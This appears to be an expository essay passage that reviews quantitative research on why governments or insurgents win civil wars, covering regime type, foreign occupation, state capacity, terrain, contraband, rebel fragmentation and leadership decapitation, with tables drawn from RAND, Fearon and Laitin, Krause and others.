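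Democracies usually fight insurgents abroad and by choice, while most dictatorships face rebels at home, as Lyall (2010) points out in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*. Most earlier studies, including Merom's, had examined only democracies, so they couldn't show whether a dictatorship would have done better. Lyall matched democracies' wars with similar wars that dictatorships fought. Among insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, he found no relationship between democracy and either the outcome or the length of the war.

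Research on civil wars in general is less settled about how long wars last. According to Horowitz, a political scientist who reviewed it, studies most often find either that authoritarian governments fight shorter wars or that the type of government makes no difference.

Even a careful comparison includes only the wars that broke out. Getmansky (2013), in *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight*, argues that insurgencies don't start at random, because people consider the likely outcome before they rebel. If democracies give people fewer reasons to rebel, or if rebels avoid the democracies most likely to beat them, democracies will face fewer and different insurgencies, which might be unusually hard to defeat. Getmansky also warns that parts of democracy may have opposite effects, which a single democracy score would hide. For example, good public services might win civilians over, while limits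 on leaders' power might make it harder to fight.

RAND sorted its 89 insurgencies by type of government, with colonial governments in a category of their own.

| Government | Government won | Insurgents won | Mixed result | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 9 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Democracy in name only | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Autocracy | 19 | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| Colonial | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

(The government victories add up to 31, although RAND counts 28 elsewhere, so some of these entries must be wrong.)

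The democracies' record of 9 wins and no losses leaves out the wars that Merom's argument is about, so it doesn't refute him. Colonial wars are in a separate row, and RAND doesn't count a democracy that fought on behalf of another government, so the American failure in Vietnam counts as a loss for South Vietnam. The table shows that democracies did well against rebels at home, but it provides little evidence about how they fare abroad.

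Governments that were democratic only in name won one of their seven decided wars, or about 15 percent, with a 95 percent interval from less than 1 percent to 58 percent. RAND's explanation is that they gain little from reform and can't use a dictatorship's harshest methods without giving up the appearance of democracy. Reforms made during a war also look like surrender to the insurgents' demands. But a hard war may also produce this kind of government. RAND says that Sri Lanka slipped from democracy into this category in response to the Tamil Tigers.

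### Why foreign occupiers do worse

Whether an incumbent is foreign predicts the outcome much better than whether it is democratic. For 1918 to 2005, Lyall and Wilson's coefficient on foreign occupation is -1.32, so an occupier had about 27 percent of a home government's odds of winning. They estimate that an occupier's chance of victory was 59 percent lower. The table gives the odds ratios implied by their coefficients and standard errors.

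| Period | Occupier's odds of winning, relative to a home government | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 to 1917 | 1.04 | 0.23 to 4.6 |
| 1918 to 2005 | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.55 |
| 1945 to 2005 | 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.53 |

Lyall and Wilson use occupation as a rough measure of nationalism. They find no effect before 1918, which they see as a sign that nationalist insurgency came with twentieth-century changes such as mass literacy and decolonization. But the interval for the early period is so wide that it includes the later effect, so the data can't show that the effect changed.

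The effect also shrinks when Lyall and Wilson allow for countries with unusually good or bad records. The odds ratio for 1918 to 2005 becomes about 0.46 and is no longer statistically significant. This check may be too strict, since the countries with bad records include Portugal, Germany and Japan, which fought insurgents largely as occupiers. Germany and Japan lost their occupied territories because the Allies defeated them in the Second World War. Lyall and Wilson say leaving out those cases did not change their results.

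Even if the effect is real, nationalism is only one possible reason for it. Mack thinks occupation can unite groups that would otherwise be rivals, and he names Malaya as an exception because the insurgents there were mostly Chinese and had little support among Malays. But a foreign power also usually has less at stake than a home government, and it can leave. A home government that loses may have no country left to govern, so it has reason to keep fighting almost regardless of its losses, whereas French politicians still had France after a withdrawal. Other states can also force an occupier out. The Dutch settled with Indonesia's nationalists after the United States threatened to cut off Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands.

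The coefficient combines all these reasons. To separate them, researchers would have to compare occupiers that had more to lose with those that had less. An occupier with many settlers or a vital border to protect should fight longer if stakes are the cause, but should do no better if nationalism is. Mack mentions the Soviet interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, where Moscow feared losing a buffer against the West and then the rest of its bloc. Soviet forces kept control both times, but crushed the resistance so quickly that these cases can't show whether Moscow would have endured a long war.

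### Who outlasts whom

Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose", and many military writers have agreed that time favors insurgents. RAND's data give little support to this as a general rule. The median war lasted ten years, and governments showed a weak tendency to do better in longer wars. RAND also counted how many wars were still going after each number of years, which allows a simple comparison of the finished ones.

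| Length of war | Government won | Insurgents won | Mixed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| 10 to 20 years | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| More than 20 years | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Governments won 46 percent of the decided wars in the top row and 70 percent of those in the bottom row. But the bottom row has only ten decided wars, and the table leaves out unresolved wars, nine of which had already lasted more than ten years. Balcells and Kalyvas found that longer civil wars ended less often in government victory.

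How long a war lasts also depends partly on how strong each side is. If weak rebels fight the longest wars, as Cunningham and colleagues argue, rebels in long wars may lose more often because they were weak from the start rather than because the war was long.

Home governments can be persistent. Sri Lanka conceded a semiautonomous zone to the Tamil Tigers in 2002, almost two decades into the war, but the Tigers kept fighting. The army then recovered and destroyed the Tigers' forces in 2009. RAND suggests that leaders unmoved by a rebellion among distant peasants may fight much harder once they feel personally threatened. Insurgents can therefore lose their advantage in resolve as they grow stronger.

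Foreign backers are less patient, a problem that RAND calls endemic. The United States grew exasperated with the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista and withdrew its political and military support in March 1958. Batista's already demoralized army failed in an offensive against Fidel Castro's rebels that summer, and his government had fallen by the end of the year. Batista had strong reasons to keep fighting, but his soldiers deserted and the United States had other interests. Mack's argument therefore applies more clearly to insurgents who need to outlast a foreign power than to those fighting a government that cannot withdraw from the country.

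Insurgents' resolve has limits too. Mack says people must believe resistance could work before a foreign threat will unite them. In much of Nazi-occupied Europe, most people thought surrender was more realistic until the war turned against Germany. Communists often led the resistance because they would have been killed if they surrendered.

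## The case that weak states, rough terrain and contraband sustain rebels

Whether resistance looks possible depends partly on whether the government can reach potential rebels. Fearon and Laitin argue that the government's reach predicts civil wars better than grievances do. On their account, wars start where the police are weak, fighters can hide and young men have little to lose by joining. Grievances may well motivate rebels, but they are too common to predict which countries will have a war. Most of the evidence for this view concerns how wars start and how long they last, so its implications for who wins are less clear.

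### Opportunity and grievance

Fearon and Laitin studied 161 countries from 1945 to 1999 and counted 127 civil wars that each killed at least 1,000 people. For every country and year, they recorded whether a war started and what the country was like beforehand. The table gives their estimates of the chance that a war would start within a decade in an otherwise typical country.

| Feature | Lower value | Higher value |
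|---|---|---|
| Income per person (1985 dollars) | $573: 18 percent | $9,505: 1 percent |
| Population | 1.4 million: 6.4 percent | 56.3 million: 16.4 percent |
| Mountains | None: 6.5 percent | About half the country: 13.2 percent |
| Fuel exports | Under a third of export revenue: 10 percent | At least a third: 21 percent |

Measures of grievance were much worse predictors of war. Among countries with similar incomes, wars were no rarer in democracies, in countries that respected civil liberties or in countries that did not discriminate against minority languages and religions. Income inequality made no clear difference either, but the data were poor and covered only 108 countries.

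Fearon and Laitin attribute this to how few fighters an insurgency needs. If 500 to 2,000 guerrillas can keep a destructive war going for years, it may not matter much how angry the average person is. The guerrillas don't need their neighbors' sympathy either. If they know who does what in each village, they can threaten to punish informers, and ethnic insurgents have often done this to their own people with great cruelty.

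The history of the European empires also fits this view. Britain, France and the other colonial powers faced fairly little armed rebellion for many years before the Second World War, although their empires were just as mountainous and ethnically diverse then as afterwards. Oppression did not suddenly get worse in 1945. Fearon and Laitin argue that rebellion increased because the war had weakened the colonial powers and the new United Nations system supported independence movements. But nationalism was spreading in the same years, so the timing doesn't prove their explanation.

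The case against grievance relies on national averages, which is its weak point. A government may treat most citizens tolerably and one region terribly, and that region can supply 2,000 fighters. The results therefore show that grievance, as measured, doesn't predict which countries have wars, but it may still predict which people within a country rebel.

### What income measures

Low income is one of the strongest predictors of civil war in these data, but there are several possible reasons. Fearon and Laitin think income mainly measures state capacity, meaning a government's ability to tax, police, administer and gather information across its territory. Richer countries also have more roads into the countryside, which leave rebels fewer places to hide. Or poverty itself may raise the risk, because a guerrilla's life is more attractive to a young man who has no job to give up.

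Their evidence against the poverty explanation is that the share of young men in the population and the share of boys in secondary school predict war less well than income does. They admit that this is not definitive. Income may be a better measure than schooling of what a young man could earn in peacetime, in which case the result is little evidence about the role of state capacity.

A better test is to look at governments that were stronger or weaker than their countries' incomes would suggest, such as those of new states. In the first two years after independence, when a government had lost the colonial power's army and had barely tested its own, the odds of a civil war starting were about five times as high as in other years. Young men's job prospects surely didn't collapse and recover that fast, so they probably don't explain the difference.

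Some poor governments, however, could rely on foreign military support. Until the late 1980s, France was ready to send troops to protect friendly rulers in its former African colonies. Only three civil wars began in those 16 countries before 1990, while 17 began in the other 25 countries of sub-Saharan Africa. With other factors held equal, the odds of war were almost three times lower in the former French colonies, although the estimate is not statistically significant. The Soviet Union's Eastern European allies, which had a similar guarantee, had no civil wars before 1991.

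Oil exporters have about twice the risk of civil war. Fearon and Laitin argue that this is because rulers with oil money don't need to build a bureaucracy that can tax the whole country, so their states are weaker than their incomes suggest. But oil money may not reach young men in the villages either, so average income would also overstate how well off potential recruits are. Both explanations predict more wars in oil states, so the higher risk isn't evidence for one over the other.

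The median country's income roughly doubled between 1950 and 1999, which by Fearon and Laitin's estimates should have cut its odds of war by about 35 percent. Yet wars kept breaking out at about the same rate. Fearon and Laitin don't know why, but they suggest that small arms became easier to get, that knowledge of guerrilla methods spread, or that some countries stayed poor.

If income is a proxy for a government's reach, an AI-run opponent able to watch and police every district would resemble the richest fifth of countries, where civil wars almost never started. If income is a proxy for poverty, the risk of revolt would depend more on how people lived under that opponent's rule.

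### The dispute over commodity exports

The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler extended the idea of opportunity by treating a rebel group somewhat like a business that must cover its costs to survive. In *Greed and grievance in civil war* (2004), they found that economic variables explained the outbreak of wars between 1960 and 1999 much better than inequality, political rights or ethnic and religious divisions did. An earlier version, *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2002), also reported a higher risk of war in countries with a large diaspora, which can send money to rebels.

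Collier and Hoeffler's best-known result was that the risk of war rose with exports of primary commodities (raw materials such as crops, oil and metals) until these made up about a third of national income, and then fell. They reasoned that rebels could finance themselves by looting such exports, but that when the share was very high, the government earned enough from them to defend itself. Newspapers around the world reported the finding, and Collier told the *New York Times* that "diamonds are the guerrilla's best friend".

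But Fearon (2005) pointed out in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* that the export figures left out diamonds, all other gems and illegal drugs, so they mainly reflected oil and cash crops such as coffee.

Fearon also found that the result depended on how Collier and Hoeffler had arranged their data. They had divided the four decades into five-year periods and asked whether a war began in each one. They had to drop any period that lacked an economic figure, which removed 27 of their 79 wars. Countries at war often can't collect statistics, so the missing cases were not a random selection.

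When Fearon rearranged the same data by single years, he recovered 16 of the lost wars, and commodity exports no longer significantly improved the predictions. He then tried multiple imputation, a method that fills each gap in the data with several plausible values and allows for the uncertainty this creates. The effect of commodity exports became much weaker in the five-year data and was not statistically significant in the yearly data. He also found almost no sign that the risk of war rises and then falls as exports increase. If there is a relationship, the risk seems to rise quickly at first and then level off.

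Fearon still thinks that rebels with better funding are more likely to start a war. He doubts that oil and coffee exports measure that funding, because rebels would need to control a national network of pipelines, roads and ports to make large profits from them. Rebels can extort money from farmers or sell a company the right to extract oil once they win, a practice that the political scientist Michael Ross calls "booty futures". Ross examined 13 wars in which natural resources seemed most likely to have played a part. He found no rebels who had raised their starting funds by looting oil or legal crops, and only one war, in the Republic of Congo in 1997, in which the sale of future oil rights had helped.

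The link with oil is the part of the result that holds up best. Fearon suggests weak administration as one explanation, and another is that oil makes control of the state a more tempting prize. He found that investors considered oil-producing governments less likely to honor contracts than other governments at the same level of income. That supports the first explanation, although a government that breaks contracts with foreign companies may still have an efficient secret police.

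### Contraband and the length of wars

Drugs and gems suit rebels better than oil because they are worth a lot for their weight. A group that holds one valley or a few mines can smuggle out drugs or gems without a port. In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?*, Fearon (2002) used a list of 122 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 to examine whether such contraband makes wars last longer.

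The question matters because the number of wars under way grew steadily for most of that period, as about 2.2 wars began each year and only about 1.8 ended. By 1999, the average war in progress had lasted 15 years. Fearon looked for features shared by the shortest wars and features shared by the longest, then used a duration model to estimate how long each kind of war lasts.

| Kind of war | Average length in years | 95 percent interval |
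|---|---|---|
| Coup or popular revolution | 3.2 | 2.2 to 4.3 |
| Eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union after communism | 4.1 | 2.2 to 7.3 |
| Colonial or other war over distant territory | 6.1 | 4.0 to 8.9 |
| None of these features | 9.8 | 7.9 to 11.9 |
| "Sons of the soil" | 28.2 | 14.0 to 51.6 |
| Rebels financed by contraband | 29.0 | 15.9 to 47.7 |

Coups and popular revolutions are short because their leaders hope to get soldiers or citizens to rush to their side. If that doesn't happen quickly, the government crushes the attempt. Guerrillas on the edge of a country try to wear the government down, which takes much longer.

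In a "sons of the soil" war, an ethnic minority in an outlying region fights migrants from the country's largest group and the state that backs them, usually over land. The term also covers conflicts over who profits from the region's natural resources. Fearon counted 17 of these wars, 11 of them in Asia. The rebellion by the Nagas and other peoples in northeast India had lasted 49 years, and the Moro rebellion in the southern Philippines had lasted 30.

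The contraband wars include those in Colombia, where rebels got part of their money from cocaine, and Angola, where they sold diamonds. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 such wars, and 11 had not ended, so Fearon had to use the model to project how long they would last. He also had to judge from histories how much each group relied on smuggling. He left out the Tamil Tigers, the Kurdish PKK and the IRA, although some accounts mention drug trafficking by all three.

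Causation may also run the other way, with some of these groups having contraband because their wars were long. Fearon notes that drug traffickers and rebels are such natural partners that any group that survives long enough may end up in the drug trade. He also chose his categories after seeing which wars had lasted, so they would be expected to fit the data well. A stronger test would apply them to wars he had not looked at.

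Income predicts well whether a war will start, but it did not reliably predict how long a war would last once Fearon accounted for these categories. Wars in poorer countries did tend to last longer, but apparently because contraband and "sons of the soil" conflicts were more common there. The type of government made no difference either.

Rebels and governments may keep fighting even when neither expects to win and both would prefer a deal that lasted. Fearon's explanation is that rebels can't trust the government to keep its promises. Suppose a government in trouble offers a region self-rule. The rebels would have to give up the strength that won them the offer, and the government could take self-rule back once it recovered. The problem is worse in "sons of the soil" wars, because both sides can foresee that the majority's demand for land will push the government to break its word.

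### Mountains on the map and in the war

Mountains seem to raise the risk of war but not insurgents' chances of winning, perhaps partly because the two studies measured terrain differently. Fearon and Laitin used the share of the whole country that is mountainous, while Lyall and Wilson averaged five altitude measurements from the area where the war took place.

A national average for terrain can be badly misleading about the ground where rebels fight. Sri Lanka's mountains are in the south-central part of the island, but the Tamil Tigers fought mainly in the low-lying north and east. The average would still count those mountains in the Tigers' favor. In a large country such as India, one figure covers both the hills of Nagaland and rebellions on the plains hundreds of miles away. Lyall and Wilson saw the same problem with languages, so they counted those spoken in Nagaland rather than in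 all of India.

Altitude is also an imperfect measure of cover. The Tibetan plateau is very high but much of it is open, while the swamps of the Mekong Delta, which sheltered Vietnamese guerrillas, are close to sea level. Fearon and Laitin's measure also leaves out swamps and jungle. So neither study shows whether forests help insurgents, and the finding on altitude doesn't rule out an effect of cover.

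Before 1918, governments tended to do worse in wars farther from the capital, although the evidence is borderline. Lyall and Wilson found no such effect in later wars. Trucks and aircraft may have made distance less of an obstacle for governments, and machine surveillance might do the same for rough terrain.

RAND classified the terrain in each of the 89 insurgencies it studied as difficult or easy. Insurgents won 19 of the 35 decided wars on difficult terrain and 7 of the 19 on easy terrain. The odds ratio is about 2, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 6.4, so the difference could be due to chance.

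### How rebels can survive without winning

Even perfect measurements might show that terrain helps insurgents last but not win. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when the extra time helps them win. It assumes that each year the government has one probability of destroying the rebels and another of giving in to them.

| Situation | Government destroys rebels, per year | Government gives in, per year | Average length | Rebels eventually win |
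|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plains near the capital | 12 percent | 4 percent | 6 years | 25 percent |
| Mountains near the capital | 6 percent | 4 percent | 10 years | 40 percent |
| Remote mountains | 6 percent | 2 percent | 12.5 years | 25 percent |

Better hiding places raise the rebels' chance of victory only if the rebels can still put pressure on the government. In the last row, the rebels are half as likely to be destroyed at any given time, but also half as likely to get what they want, because the government can ignore a war so far from the capital. The war therefore lasts twice as long as on the plains, and the rebels' overall chance of winning is the same.

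Contraband could work in a similar way. It buys weapons and food, but it may also tie fighters to the mines or coca fields that fund them, and a leader who profits from the war has less reason to end it. UNITA had diamonds as well as foreign sponsors and still lost. Colombia's FARC, which earned money from cocaine for decades, signed a peace agreement in 2016 without having taken power. But the Taliban taxed opium and won, so drug money doesn't prevent victory.

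Holding territory is a sign that insurgents have survived the most dangerous early stage. RAND found that 74 of its 89 groups had held territory at some point. Of those whose wars were decided, 22 won and 23 lost. Groups that never held territory had nearly the same record, with four wins and five losses.

### Whether weak states lose

The evidence that state capacity helps governments defeat insurgencies is mixed. Capacity should matter more directly for winning, since a government that can't police its countryside is poorly placed to retake it, but Lyall and Wilson found that energy consumption per person, their measure of state capacity, had no reliable effect on outcomes in any period. As with democracies, part of the reason may be that strong states stop the easier insurgencies before they become wars and so face only the ones that are hardest to defeat.

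RAND rated governments on whether they could enforce their laws and collect taxes throughout the country. Insurgents won 17 of 24 decided wars against governments whose strength was low or falling, none of 11 against those of medium strength and 9 of 19 against strong ones. RAND suspects the middle group's record is a statistical accident. The "low or falling" category is also a problem, because governments lose control of territory as they lose a war, and some may have been weak for that reason.

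The difference between rural and urban countries is clearer.

| Share of population in cities | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed result | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 40 percent | 19 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 40 to 70 percent | 5 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| More than 70 percent | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

In decided wars, insurgents' odds of winning were almost seven times as high in the least urban countries as in the rest, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 22. Insurgents also won more often in poorer countries, taking 15 of 23 decided wars where incomes were below $2,000 per person, but only 2 of 9 where incomes were above $7,000.

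Cities are dangerous for insurgents partly because informers are harder to identify there than in a village, where everyone may know who spoke to the police. Uruguay's Tupamaros, urban guerrillas organized in separate cells, lost most of their leaders to prison in a fairly short campaign. Insurgents in rural countries can also promise land to poor farmers, as Mao's followers and many others did.

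Some of the rural advantage comes from the end of colonialism. RAND's cases include seven wars against colonial or white-minority rule in sub-Saharan Africa, and insurgents won six of them. But even if all seven were in the least urban group, insurgents would still have won 13 of the other 20 decided wars in that group. A bigger problem is that poor, rural countries also differ from richer, more urban ones in other ways. When RAND combined urbanization and income into one index and controlled for factors such as foreign support, government strength and government popularity, higher urbanization and income still favored governments, but the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

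Public support seems to matter little for whether a war starts, but it may matter more for who wins. In RAND's data, leaving aside wars over secession or autonomy, popular insurgents won 10 of 12 decided wars and unpopular ones won 4 of 15. These figures may overstate the effect of popularity, because the analysts knew how each war had ended when they judged it, and people may support a movement because it is about to win. Still, it makes sense that support would matter more for winning. A few hundred fighters can survive in the hills by frightening villagers into silence, but overthrowing a government usually takes many more people, including some who work for it.

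## The case that rebel organization decides the war

As an insurgency grows, its leaders have more fighters to control and often more rivals who claim to speak for the same cause. Cohesion is how well a single organization holds together, including whether its fighters obey orders and stay. Fragmentation is the division of a movement into several organizations that may compete or fight each other. *A Plague of Initials* (Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour, 2012) cites an estimate that rebels splintered in almost half of all civil wars since 1989.

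### Why some groups hold together

*Organizing Insurgency* (Staniland 2012) traces a group's discipline to the ties its founders had before the war. Founders usually recruit through an existing party, religious movement or clan, and the new organization inherits that network's strengths and weaknesses.

In *Networks of Rebellion*, Staniland sorts groups by two kinds of ties, those among leaders and those between leaders and local communities. Integrated groups have both. Vanguard groups have close-knit leaders but little control over villages, while parochial groups have strong local units but a weak center. Groups with neither kind of tie are the most likely to fall apart.

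The main evidence comes from Kashmir, where Pakistan gave several insurgent groups substantial money and training between 1988 and 2003. The groups still differed in how well they controlled their fighters, so foreign money can't fully explain that control.

Jeremy Weinstein puts more weight on money in *Inside Rebellion* (2007). Leaders who have cash from the start, whether from minerals, drugs or a foreign sponsor, can pay recruits immediately, which attracts opportunists. Leaders without cash can offer only promises, so they attract people who believe in the cause and are willing to wait. Opportunists are more likely to rob and abuse civilians, and a commander who punishes them may lose them. Weinstein contrasts Uganda's National Resistance Army, which was poor and fairly disciplined, with Renamo in Mozambique, which had foreign backing and was notorious for its brutality.

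The two arguments are compatible if easy money does the most harm where leaders have no trusted network for screening recruits. But they are better at explaining how rebels behave than who wins. Weinstein considers both the National Resistance Army and the main organization of Peru's Shining Path disciplined, yet the National Resistance Army took power in 1986 and Shining Path lost.

### Three measures of a divided movement

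Bakke and colleagues argue that two features of a rebel movement matter as much as the number of organizations in it, which is often all that studies of fragmentation count. One is whether the organizations belong to shared institutions, such as a joint command, and how far those institutions can constrain them. The other is whether one organization holds most of the power or several are about equally strong. The table shows Bakke and colleagues' predictions.

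| Type of movement | Chance of infighting | Likely form |
|---|---|---|
| Many organizations, weak institutions, power evenly spread | Very high | Small, widespread, indecisive clashes |
| The same, but few organizations | Lower | Fighting that draws in the whole movement |
| The same as the first, but strong institutions | Lower | Fights with newcomers or groups that leave |
| The same as the first, but one dominant organization | Lower | Decisive attacks on particular rivals |

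The Tamil movement in Sri Lanka went through several of these stages. In its early years, many small armed groups clashed over recruits and territory. In 1986 the increasingly powerful Tamil Tigers set out to destroy the others, including former allies, and by the end of the decade they dominated the movement. Infighting then declined until a Tiger commander, Colonel Karuna, broke away in the east.

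Institutions decided the war in Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region of Azerbaijan. When fighting began in 1988, as many as fifty Armenian paramilitary groups took part. In 1992 a defense committee started merging them into a regular army, while Azerbaijan's militias remained divided. The Armenian side had won by the 1994 ceasefire.

Bakke and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their predictions, not to test them. Their broader study, *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow* (2012), counted the factions in a sample of groups seeking self-determination between 1960 and 2008. Where more factions competed, there was more violence against the state, but also more fighting between factions and more attacks on civilians of their own ethnic group. Existing factions tended to respond to a new one with violence. If civilians respond to attacks on them by informing, as they seem to have done in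 Iraq, fragmentation also helps the government find insurgents.

### Movements with one dominant group

Krause argues in *The Structure of Success* that a national movement is most likely to win when one group is much stronger than all the others. An alliance of strong groups isn't enough, because each still worries about its position after victory. Krause counts a group as a serious rival if it has at least a third of the strongest group's members, money or seats in shared political bodies.

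Krause assumes that every group cares most about its own survival and power. A dominant group expects to run the new state, so winning the war best serves its own interests. A weaker rival may prefer no victory to one that puts the dominant group in office. It can gain recruits by attacking the government, which often knows less about small groups, while the largest group suffers the retaliation. The rival can also wreck negotiations or drag the movement into a war it isn't ready for.

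Fatah's behavior changed with its rank among Palestinian groups. In 1965 it had a few hundred members and was the weakest of four significant groups, and it attacked Israel against the wishes of the other three. By 1970 it was the strongest and wanted to avoid a war with Jordan. Its rival, the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, hijacked three airliners and held more than 300 passengers at a desert airstrip near Amman. Fatah pressed for the return of the planes, but the Popular Front blew them up. The Jordanian army then routed the Palestinian groups and killed thousands of people.

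Krause divided the Palestinian and Algerian movements into 17 campaigns. He counted winning a state as total success, gaining territory or governing institutions as moderate success, and United Nations recognition as limited success.

| Movement | Campaigns | Campaigns with gains | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant group | 2 | 2 | Algerian independence; the Palestinian Authority |
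| Strong groups in one alliance | 3 | 1 | United Nations recognition of the Palestinian movement |
| Strong groups without a common alliance | 12 | 0 | Nothing |

If the three campaigns with gains had been distributed at random among the 17, there would have been only about a 2 percent chance that those three included both campaigns with a dominant group. Comparing campaigns within the same movement also holds the enemy and the goal roughly constant. But the campaigns are not independent, and the result depends heavily on two of them. Krause later extended the argument to the Zionist and Irish movements in *Rebel Power*, which covers 44 campaigns according to Boston College Libraries (2018).

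Several specialists who reviewed that book questioned its argument in McAllister, Bakke and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 16* (2018). Adria Lawrence pointed out that the FLN, Algeria's dominant group from 1958, won independence despite military defeats, so politics in France may have mattered more than the FLN's control of the movement. Some earlier Algerian leaders wanted French citizenship or a republic federated with France, so their failure to win independence is weak evidence about the effect of their organization.

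Morocco is a counterexample. France removed the leaders of the main nationalist movement in 1952 and exiled the sultan in 1953. The movement fragmented, and guerrilla campaigns broke out in the cities and the countryside. France then brought back the sultan and granted independence, largely to concentrate on keeping Algeria.

Another reviewer, Wendy Pearlman, objected to dividing a long struggle into separate successes and failures. Ireland's Easter Rising of 1916 counts as a failure, yet it helped create the dominant movement that followed. The classification of a campaign can also change. In his article, Krause classifies the Palestinian campaign of 1996 to 2000 as a failure, but in his book, as Pearlman describes it, he classifies 1995 to 2000 as a moderate success.

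### Why divided movements get more concessions

Other evidence suggests that division can help a movement. Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham (2011), in *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede*, found that internally divided separatist movements received concessions at a much higher rate than unitary ones, and that the most divided were the most likely to receive them. (She also co-wrote *A Plague of Initials*. The Cunningham who wrote about weak rebels in *It Takes Two* is a different researcher.) One possible reason is that a government facing both moderates and radicals can strengthen the moderates by granting them concessions they can show their supporters.

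This conflicts with Krause's result less than it seems, because the two studies count different things as success. Official status for a minority's language would be a concession, for example, but on Krause's scale the movement would still have failed. Suppose, for illustration, that divided movements win partial concessions in 40 percent of disputes and independence in 5 percent, while unitary movements win partial concessions in 20 percent and independence in 15 percent. Divided movements would appear more successful in a study that counted any gain, by 45 percent to 35, but unitary movements would lead by 15 percent to 5 if only independence counted.

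Cunningham also found that concessions to unitary movements were better at settling disputes than concessions to divided ones. A government may make small offers to a divided movement as part of the bargaining, without expecting them to settle the dispute. Cunningham's *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013) found that divided movements were much more likely to end up in a civil war. RAND concluded that wars are harder to end, especially by negotiation, when there are more than two centers of power.

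Division may therefore help a movement win some concessions while making it harder to win all its demands or reach peace. In Lyall and Wilson's terms, it could lead to more draws without more defeats for the incumbent. Cunningham's data only partly settle the question for insurgencies, because they include disputes that never became wars.

### Whether losing causes the split

A movement may also fragment because it is losing. *One for All* (2023), a study of armed groups that fought their governments between 1946 and 2008, found that massive state violence against a group's civilian supporters raised the risk of fragmentation. Such violence can break the bonds between fighters and disrupt coordination within the group. Governments also split movements by buying off some members, as Sudan did with former rebels in Darfur.

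A group's dominance could be as much a result of success as a cause of it. The FLN absorbed several rival organizations as it grew, and people have good reason to join the group that looks most likely to win. Krause reduces this problem by ranking the groups at the start of each campaign. Bakke and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead infer a group's power from the outcomes of battles and elections, but in a study of who wins, that measure would include part of the outcome the study is trying to explain.

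The order of events sometimes helps show whether a split contributed to a rebel group's defeat. In the fighting that followed Karuna's split from the Tamil Tigers, the group eventually lost the east in 2007, and the army destroyed it two years later. The split clearly hurt the Tigers, but it may not have been decisive, because they also lacked a reliable foreign haven and a state sponsor.

### Hierarchies and networks

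Even a movement with only one organization has to decide how tightly to control its members. In a hierarchy, orders pass down a clear chain of command, while in a network, small units act largely on their own. Uruguay's security forces dismantled the Tupamaros even though the movement had designed itself as a network, which should be harder to destroy. The Tupamaros formed columns of 30 to 50 people, each divided into cells of five to ten, and gave every column its own supplies and intelligence so that a single surviving column could rebuild the movement.

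RAND found that hierarchical insurgents won 20 wars and lost 18, while networked ones won 3 and lost 7. The odds ratio is about 2.6 in favor of hierarchies, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.6 to 12. RAND says networks lost significantly more often than they won, but their ten decided wars are too few to support that.

The coding may also favor hierarchies. RAND's analysts usually classified Marxist groups as hierarchical because hierarchy matched their ideology, even when local units had considerable freedom, as the Vietcong's did. Urban groups tend to be networks, and insurgents do worse in urban countries for other reasons. RAND suggests that weak groups may form networks because they can't enforce a hierarchy.

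A loose network may be better at surviving than at winning. In southern Thailand, two Malay Muslim groups with clear chains of command weakened in the 1980s, joined with a splinter group in a loose coalition, and collapsed after Malaysia denied them sanctuary. The insurgency that returned around 2001 consists largely of independent cells. RAND's analysts doubted that the government could end it by killing leaders, but they also expected the insurgents to achieve little beyond continued chaos unless they developed a central command.

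### Killing or capturing leaders

Hierarchical groups are more vulnerable to the loss of a leader, especially a charismatic one. RAND names UNITA, the Kurdish PKK and the Shining Path among the groups that suffered major setbacks or defeat after governments killed or captured their leaders. Groups led by councils, such as Hamas and South Africa's African National Congress, lost important leaders and carried on. That advantage would matter more against an AI-run opponent able to find leaders quickly. These are selected examples, though, and a fair test has to account for governments choosing whose leaders to target.

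Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) compares successful and failed attempts to kill or capture top insurgent leaders, using 118 attempts from 90 counterinsurgency campaigns. Governments had tried to remove the leader of every group in the comparison, and luck often decides whether a raid or a bomb succeeds. After successful attempts, campaigns ended sooner, governments won more often and violence was more likely to fall than after failed ones.

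This is stronger evidence than a comparison between groups that lost leaders and groups that didn't. But an attempt's success doesn't depend only on luck. A group full of informers is easier to hit and probably closer to defeat already, so some of the apparent effect may come from weakness that existed before the attempt.

Bryan Price reached a similar conclusion about terrorist groups in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), which followed 207 of them between 1970 and 2008. Groups that lost their leaders were more likely to end, but the effect faded as groups aged. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009), a study of 298 cases of leadership targeting between 1945 and 2004, found much less benefit. Removing leaders did not usually make groups collapse, and it seemed especially ineffective against large, old, religious or separatist groups. In later work, Jordan attributed this resilience to bureaucracy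 and popular support, which allow an organization to replace its leaders and keep operating.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Jordan asked whether a group became inactive soon after losing its leader, while Price allowed for a slower decline and Johnston looked at the course of whole wars. Jordan's comparison with groups that kept their leaders may also understate the benefit of removing a leader, since governments have most reason to target groups that are hard to destroy. But Price and Jordan agree that older organizations withstand the loss better. An insurgency that has lasted long enough to threaten a government has often had time to prepare successors.

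## The case that unarmed mass resistance succeeds more often

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Most armed groups stay small because they have to hide from the government and screen recruits for informers, while unarmed movements can recruit openly.

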